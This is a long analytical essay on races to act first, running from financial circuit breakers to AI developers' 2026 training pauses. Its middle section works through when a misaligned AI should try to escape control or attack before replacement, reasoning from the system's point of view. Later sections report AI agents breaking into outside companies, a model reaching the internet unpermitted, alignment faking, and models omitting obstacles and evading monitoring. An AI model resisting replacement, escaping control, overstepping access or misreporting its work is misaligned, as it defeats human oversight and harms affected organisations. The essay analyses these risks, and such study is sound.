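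Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. This protected people who had sold good shares for pennies, but it can hurt the buyers who help end a crash. Suppose a trader buys a $100 share for $39 and resells it for $60. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still owes someone a share that now costs $100, and the expected gain of $21 becomes a loss of $40. A trader who fears this may not buy. CME Group therefore called for exchanges to set cancellation rules in advance.

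Pauses in trading are simpler, but they raise the question of how much time people need. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two American regulators thought that the five-second pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after important news. Computers can cancel orders in that time, but a person has barely begun to read the headline. American exchanges now halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, and again if it falls by 13 percent. If it falls by 20 percent, they close for the day.

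In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batch auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more people would be willing to offer shares at any moment. Since these auctions run all the time, nobody needs to decide when an emergency has begun.

### When a pause makes people hurry

An expected pause gives people a reason to act before it starts. An investor who fears being unable to sell for the rest of the day may sell now, which pushes prices closer to the level that triggers a trading halt and frightens others into selling too. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is a form of preemption in which investors try to sell before the halt as well as before each other.

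This happened in China in January 2016, after the country introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell by 5 percent and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 percent. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both limits. On 7 January, it reached the first limit within about 15 minutes of the opening and the second within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

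The two limits were very close together, so anyone still trying to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, and prices might have fallen just as far without the rule.

More careful studies support the idea with some reservations. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. Prices sped up towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show in a mathematical model that a market-wide halt can make falling prices more volatile and more likely to reach the level that triggers the halt.

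Exchanges don't have to give up on halts. A halt is less likely to cause a rush to trade if its limit is far from normal price movements, or if traders can't predict exactly when it will begin. A waiting period for AI development could cause a similar rush if developers knew it was coming and had time to finish a project first.

### AI and faster financial crises

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that AI could make small financial shocks milder and large ones more severe. If a bank's AI decides that a fall in prices is temporary, it can buy cheaply and steady the market. If it decides that a real crisis has begun, its best move may be to sell before anyone else does. Other banks' systems may reach the same conclusion at almost the same time, especially if they were trained on similar data. A crisis that once took days or weeks might then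 take minutes or hours.

This argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet seen a major crisis of that kind. But the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed that people who share information and advisers can already react together within a day. AI systems that also share the same training could react even more alike.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks may need emergency lending that starts automatically under rules set in advance, because officials could be too slow to approve each loan. Such a system would have avoided some of the missed deadlines at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). It would also have to determine whether a failing bank was solvent, and experts still disagree years later about whether SVB was.

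### What markets have that AI development lacks

Every trade in the E-Mini goes through one exchange, so the exchange's owner can pause all traders at once, even those who want to continue. No trader falls behind a rival during the pause. AI developers have no common operator that can pause them all. A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, as Anthropic believed had happened when it held back Mythos.

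An exchange can cancel a trade and return the money and shares because it has a record of who sold what to whom. Cancelling undoes many of the trade's consequences, though a trader may still be left with a loss. A developer that has published a powerful AI model can't reverse the release in this way because it can't collect all the copies.

A central bank can stop a bank run because it can create the money that depositors are afraid of losing. If they know that the Fed will lend a sound bank enough to pay everyone, they have much less reason to withdraw. AI developers also fear losing something to their rivals, such as customers or a decisive lead, but no institution can give every developer a lead over the others.

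Financial losses are also easier to share and survive. The three bank failures of 2023 cost the government's deposit insurance fund, which banks finance through premiums, about $38.3 billion. Other companies invested in Knight to keep it operating. People can suffer badly in a financial crisis, but society usually recovers and can write better rules afterwards. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance after the bank failures of the early 1930s, and its exchanges introduced halts for individual shares after the Flash Crash.

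The comparison with finance is closest for an AI service that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can suspend the service as an exchange suspends trading, and can set in advance a limit that triggers the suspension, so that nobody has to diagnose the problem first.

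## AI systems as the ones who act first

A developer can suspend an AI system only while it runs on computers the developer controls. A misaligned system that foresaw suspension might have a reason to act first. If it did, the developer would have no time to object.

A system could seek more computing power and continued operation because they would help it achieve many other goals, so this argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the claim is conditional, because whether a capable system resists intervention depends on the system and the limits around it.

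### Why a misaligned system might not wait

The case for early action has five premises:

1. **The system has a goal that its developer doesn't share.** The goal also has to reach beyond the task at hand, or the system would have no stake in what happens next year.
2. **It can plan around other people's decisions.** A system that couldn't foresee a shutdown would do nothing to prevent one.
3. **It expects to lose its position.** Its developer might retrain or replace it, or a rival system might overtake it.
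4. **Losing its position would defeat its goal.** A successor would use the same computers for something else.
5. **Its chance of success now is better than its chance later.** The later chance has to allow for the possibility that the system won't be there to try.

The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the reason for the third premise. A system whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than one with 80 percent overlap, so the owner will want to replace the first with the second, as software companies routinely retire old versions of their products.

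There is some evidence for the second premise. Salib and Goldstein describe a study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude to be misaligned. During testing, the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. This shows that a model trained to be misaligned can reason this way, but not that ordinary training would lead a model to do so.

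The fifth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of permanently escaping its developer's control if it tries today. If it waits a year, the chance rises to 40 percent as people come to rely on it in more places. Suppose also that a failed attempt is no worse for its goal than being replaced. If *r* is the chance that the developer replaces it during the year, waiting gives it a 40 × (1 − *r*) percent chance of escaping. This is below 10 percent only if *r* is above 75 percent, so the system should act now only if it is fairly sure it will be replaced within the year.

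The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the system values success in a year 10 percent less than success today, the threshold falls to about 72 percent. But a failed attempt might be worse than quiet replacement, for example if it led people to delete other systems with the same goal. If success counts as 1, replacement as 0 and a failed attempt as −0.1, acting now is worth 0.01 and acting in a year is worth 0.34, so the system should wait unless the chance of replacement is above 97 percent.

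Competition between developers can raise *r*. At a company that replaced its models slowly, *r* might be 30 percent, and waiting would give the system a 28 percent chance of success. If a race pushed *r* up to 90 percent, waiting would give it only a 4 percent chance. Other changes, such as better monitoring, could also lower the system's chance of succeeding later if it had not been replaced. If that chance fell to 8 percent, the system would do better to act now even if nobody planned to replace it.

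When the system acts may also depend on whether it knows when it will be replaced. If it knew the exact date, it could wait until the last day to act. If it might be replaced on any day, it would risk losing its chance each day it waited.

### Waiting or bargaining instead

A weak system's chance of success may be below 10 percent. Salib and Goldstein think that systems people can reliably control, including today's, have nothing to gain by attacking because they would almost certainly fail. Such a system would do better to wait.

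Waiting can make the system more dangerous. If *r* is 50 percent in the example, a system that waits has a 20 percent overall chance of success, twice its chance if it acts at once. An early attempt would probably fail, and people would learn from it. A developer that promised never to replace the system would remove its reason to hurry, but would also raise its eventual chance of success to 40 percent. The promise would make people safer only if the system then preferred not to make any attempt.

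Humans and AI might avoid a war by bargaining, because conflict is wasteful. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting. If they settle, they can also share the 20 percent that the war would have destroyed.

The same arithmetic applies to a weaker system. If it has a 10 percent chance of winning, war is worth 8 percent to the system and 72 percent to people, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave the system between 8 and 28 percent.

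But each side would also have to trust the other to keep the bargain, which is the commitment problem Fearon described between countries. A company could later take back computing power it had given a system, and a system that accepted a small share while weak might demand more as it grew stronger.

### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems that are powerful enough to threaten people but not powerful enough to win easily. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human "attack" includes shutting a system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so what a company regards as routine maintenance may count as one. The payoffs for either side are:

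| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 3,000 | 0 |
| **This side attacks** | 5,000 | 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has reason to fear the other's first move, and even a side that fully trusted the other would gain 2,000 by attacking. Each also has reason to make the other's defeat permanent, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

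The company that decides to shut a system down gets most of the benefit, while many other people bear the risk that the system retaliates. If the system expected governments to help the company, it might treat all of humanity as its opponent.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the system wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. They also reject a simple promise not to delete it. If the promise made obedience worth 1,500 to the system and left people with 3,500, both would prefer this to fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, since the system needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the system alone. People could also break the promise later, and if they expected AI to grow stronger, they would have reason to attack while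 they still could.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce small trades. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is mild. Suppose the relationship has a 0.1 percent chance of ending after each trade. The expected value of all future trade is then 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and no number of trades can bring it to 5,000. Trade is worth more than an attack only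 if that chance is below 0.06 percent. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon would therefore have little reason to value trade, unless its new rights also protected it from replacement.

Even if trade is valuable enough, the result is a coordination game in which both sides may still attack out of fear. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think that legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. How much trust each side needs depends on what peaceful trade is worth:

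| Value of continued trade to each side | How sure a side must be that the other won't attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

So if trade were worth only slightly more than an attack, it would keep the peace only between sides that trusted each other almost completely. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger. They cite evidence that trade tends to go with peace among people, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. It is unclear how far this applies to AI systems, and heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914.

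Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that a misaligned system could use its earnings to become more dangerous. A system that would have lost an early conflict might trade peacefully for years, grow too strong to resist and then attack. They reply that conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can only prevent or delay it. They would also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, with heavy penalties for violations.

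Whether giving AI systems rights makes people safer depends on how likely conflict is without those rights. Suppose people would lose an early conflict 10 percent of the time and a later one 60 percent of the time, and that rights would delay any conflict and reduce its chance to 10 percent. With rights, people would then lose 6 percent of the time. If conflict is certain without rights, granting them lowers the danger from 10 to 6 percent. But if developers could keep control without rights 70 percent of the time, granting them doubles the danger from 3 to 6 percent.

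The proposal also assumes that people will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI better than people at everything could gain by leaving them its least valuable work. This would no longer hold if people needed energy that the AI could put to better use. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, since nobody may know exactly when the systems become dangerous. But they accept that rights could be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of ordinary economic life, so granting them might itself be irreversible.

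### Racing to make commitments

AI systems might also hurry to act before other AI systems do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race in which an agent gains by being the first to commit irreversibly. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash.

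Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of computing power. If neither commits to a minimum share, each gets 50. If one commits to accepting no less than 80, the other does best to take 20. If both commit to 80 without knowing about the other's commitment, they cannot agree and both get nothing. A system should commit if it estimates that the chance the other has done so is below 60 percent. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 60 percent of the time. Both get nothing 36 percent of the time, and each gets 32 units on average, compared with 50 if neither committed.

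Kokotajlo points out that being "first" here depends more on what each agent knows when it decides than on which agent decides earlier. An agent can make its own commitment until it learns of another's, after which it can only respond. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about others, although both would make better commitments if they first took time to think.

In his example, two AI systems each decide to resist bullying and punish it severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Roughly, the first solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Both rules are reasonable, but they can produce different divisions. When the two systems meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying,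 and their commitments lock them into war.

A clever system might foresee this, but Kokotajlo argues that the pressure is to commit early, perhaps before the system has become that clever. People rarely ruin themselves this way, but they also find it hard to make binding commitments. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat, but an AI that could rewrite its own code might be able to bind itself to one like it.

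Agents would have no reason to race to commit first if others refused to give in to such commitments. But a refusal works only if others know about it before they commit, so it may also have to come early.

This problem could affect a well-aligned system too. A system that wanted to protect people might commit to a threat on their behalf, and they might not find out until the system could no longer back out. All this is theoretical, and Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about.

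### War games between language models

In an early study of language models in simulated conflicts, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of fictional countries. All five escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They didn't have to do what they had announced, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

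At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model went at least as far as each level:

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited use of nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 twice chose something slightly less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents then turned its choice into all-out war. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, which contradicts the main text.)

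No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. In games with no stated deadline, it used nuclear weapons once in six games and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Two games ended with a nuclear strike on the last turn. These strikes resemble the behaviour of a system that has information about exactly when its developer will replace it and so waits until the last moment to act.

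But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the games without them. In some, a regime's survival was at stake, and in others, each side had reason to fear a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, though he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to point to the deadline. If he is right, a developer that tested a model only without time pressure could wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

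In games between a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before their opportunity passed. But their instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to attack. The games therefore don't show that models would follow the logic of preventive war without such a prompt.

Another problem is that the scoring rules rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated more, and a side that gained enough of it won. A model that understood the game would therefore escalate even if it could show restraint elsewhere. It is hard to tell from the results whether the models were reckless or just good at the game.

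Payne's games had no human players to compare the models with. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

The models may also have been imitating the Cold War writing in their training data. Payne doubts this explains everything, because the same set-up produced very different games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself, it crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7.

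More games could settle some of these questions, but they couldn't show what a model would do with real weapons and real casualties. The games also don't directly test the argument that a misaligned system has reason to act early, because each model played a leader loyal to a country and nobody had told it that a developer was about to replace it.

### Acting without permission

A system might also act without permission when nobody plans to replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may choose an action simply because it improves the chance of completing a task. Suppose a developer tests how well a system can hack, and the system breaks into an outside company's computers to get information that would raise its score. A promise not to replace the system would not have prevented the break-in, because the system was trying to complete its assigned task.

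Competition between developers could still contribute indirectly to such a case, for example if the developer rushed the test setup and left the system connected to the internet. The outside company could object in time only if somebody noticed the break-in while it was happening. If the break-in lasted two days and the developer needed a week to trace it to its own system, the company could object only after the damage was done.

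## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed some of its training without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

In the race models by Tan and by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that fears being beaten accepts large risks to come first. If real developers behaved this way, they would make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do and would rarely slow down alone. Their written policies fit that prediction better than their conduct in the second half of 2026 does.

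### Policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. The version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more careful than the other developer.

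The reasoning resembles Conitzer's example of the flammable house, where a second candle adds no danger. If a rival has already released a system that helps people make biological weapons, a second such system might add little danger. But if the harms add up, the second system could do as much harm as the first, and OpenAI's own conditions would rule out the change. OpenAI would have to decide which case applied while losing customers to the rival.

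Requiring OpenAI to remain more careful than the rival may not limit it much either. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and still meet that requirement.

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead. The company's main justification was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. PC Gamer quotes a passage from the new policy, which warns that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest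 protections would set the pace".

Like Tan, Anthropic assumed that its rivals would go ahead anyway. In June it offered to slow down if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Such an offer can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that refuses it gains no head start. But a single refusal cancels the slowdown, and the offer is useless if nobody can check who has slowed down.

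The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow all frontier AI development.

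That is a weaker claim than saying no company can slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, came closer to the stronger claim when he wrote in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Some of the signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, could slow their own companies down.

All this suggests that developers expect competition to limit their caution. It is weaker evidence that competition has made them less careful, since a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons might also blame its rivals. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the companies are partly responsible for the pressure they complain about. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments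 into law.

### How much the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down parts of their work in 2026:

| What the company did | How long it lasted | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release (August) | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that its model Astra was dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned run of that training (August) | Until 28 August | The same |
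| Anthropic paused some training (summer) | Several weeks | Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model reached the internet without permission |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | It released a successor about two months later | Its researchers raised safety concerns |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |
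| Anthropic kept new frontier models out of research on more capable ones (November) | 14 days after training each model | No specific incident |

The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said elsewhere that it had not paused all research, training or products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any point since the company began counting in January 2025, though many small experiments may have replaced a few large ones.

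The pause has ended, but OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power this work needs. By that estimate, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do 120 hours of the same work with the computing power OpenAI needs for 100.

The September pause was broader. It began after a model in training queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. An automatic shutdown failed, and Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that about two and a half hours passed between the start of a human review and the end of the run. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after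 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

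OpenAI seems to have sacrificed more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the product was nearly ready. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. But the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the new model was safer than the one OpenAI had shelved. They do suggest that shelving one model only briefly delayed more capable systems.

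Anthropic's November delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

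The 14-day rule probably sets Anthropic's research back by much less than 14 days, because its researchers can still use older models during the wait. Suppose those models make research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. The researchers then get 90 percent as much done during the wait as they would have with the new model, so they lose about 1.4 days of progress. The wait could still be worthwhile, since safety researchers can study the new model in the meantime. Diario TI reports that Amodei admits the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

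### What their rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. OpenAI had not yet announced the pause, and Anthropic had presumably planned the release long before, so the timing isn't evidence that Anthropic took advantage of the pause. But a company that pauses can't expect its rivals to delay releases they have already planned.

In September, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said that Amodei's call for slower progress pointed towards the "right path forward", according to Business Standard. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Hassabis might sincerely want everyone to slow down rather than race, and still prefer racing to slowing down alone.

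Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A pretraining delay in November affects models due to reach customers months later, so nobody could yet know how much business Anthropic would lose from it.

Some evidence suggests that one company's caution influenced another, but it is hard to interpret. In mid-August, after OpenAI had begun to slow down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability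 and privacy work until their teams met security targets. Anthropic might have been responding to OpenAI, but it was also dealing with its own break-ins.

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman quickly agreed that OpenAI would do the same.

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed standards for the whole industry. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. OpenAI also committed to publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial value of that information. The proposal included no numerical threshold or timetable.

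Altman and Brockman called for common standards partly because restraint had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a "real competitive cost" from its 11-day pause in September and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. This supports the race models' claim that restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage, although the disadvantage was not large enough to prevent the pause.

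### Why they slowed down

A developer whose agents have broken into another company has good reason to pause even if it cares only about itself. It doesn't know what else the agents can reach, and a second break-in could be worse. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Any that had suffered damage might sue, and if OpenAI had kept training similar systems before fixing the problem, a court might ask why. Security, liability and concern for the public were all reasons to pause, so it's impossible to tell from the pauses alone which mattered most.

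OpenAI's rules may also have had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The framework requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities during development as well as before release. OpenAI didn't invoke the framework's clause about rivals in the August post or in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it announced on 1 September that its safeguards were sufficient for release. But OpenAI interprets its own rules, and it decided the safeguards were sufficient less than four weeks after announcing that Astra might be at the Critical level.

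Investor pressure is often cited as a reason developers can't slow down. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that stock markets strongly discourage restraint. AI shares did fall after Amodei's September essay, but WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay.

That rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors could also have known about the delay already, because Anthropic's October prospectus had listed it among the risks to the business.

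Developers also have a safety argument for hurrying. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument resembles Tan's saviour premium, where a developer goes first because it thinks a rival's system would be more dangerous.

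Short pauses are compatible with the race models if we allow for different amounts of restraint. In the RAND model's example, winning is worth 80 more to a competitor than losing. A short pause that reduces its chance of winning from 50 to 48 percent therefore lowers its expected payoff by 1.6, while a long slowdown that reduces the chance to 25 percent lowers it by 20. If the extra safety from either is worth 5 to the competitor, it will accept the pause and refuse the slowdown.

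OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the leaders, and both slowed down the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. Their behaviour is poor evidence of what a struggling company would do. Outsiders also mostly hear about pauses that companies choose to announce, and seldom about training runs that went ahead despite someone's doubts. A much better test would be a developer that gave up most of its lead for safety while a close rival continued. Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing Mythos is the closest example, although the estimate of what it lost by waiting is its own.

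### Too little, self-serving or a cartel

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the developers' standards are far too low, even when the developers meet them. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if those practices are inadequate.

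Tech Trenches argues that the November announcement served Anthropic's interests. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will be able to check when training really begins, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something in the schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is more suspicious of the publicity than of the delay. It notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

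Anthropic's lobbying gives critics firmer evidence. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft law in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei argued that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or its public and private positions may have differed.

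Other critics fear that established developers will use safety rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that large developers can afford the lawyers and would end up writing the rules. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would face the full cost when it reached the frontier. If compliance cost $500 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and half at one earning $1 billion.

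An agreement among developers to slow down could also resemble a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Such an agreement could both reduce the danger and protect the leaders' profits, so evidence that it was profitable wouldn't prove it was unnecessary.

### Amodei's race to the top

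*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top". Amodei says this means that a company shows a responsible practice is possible and relies on competition for staff, customers and good publicity to make others adopt it. He says it doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In his view, Anthropic has accepted real losses of revenue and of its lead, and its record supports the strategy.

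Mowshowitz finds the recruitment effect plausible, but he worries that candidates might praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the argument for staying in the lead. The evidence for the recruitment effect is mostly Amodei's own account.

OpenAI agreed almost at once to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. That promise could expose some of a company's secrets, but it didn't by itself require anyone to stop training. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, because its rivals might not pause too and it could have lost its lead. Competition may therefore spread safety practices more easily when they burden a company less, though two cases, chosen because their history is easiest to follow, are too few to be sure.

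An expensive practice that companies abandon might still have been useful. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining Anthropic's change of policy, describes the hope that voluntary practices would give regulators something to build on even if companies' commitments weren't ironclad. Amodei has come to rely on regulators doing so. He argues that the law should bind every frontier developer because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

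## How others could be given time to object

The law Amodei wants would mainly give people more time to step in before a developer goes too far. Other proposals would reduce the reward for coming first, penalize unsafe actions, or let rivals monitor each other. These proposals often depend on each other. A waiting period, for example, achieves little if a developer can hide the model it applies to.

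### A legal waiting period

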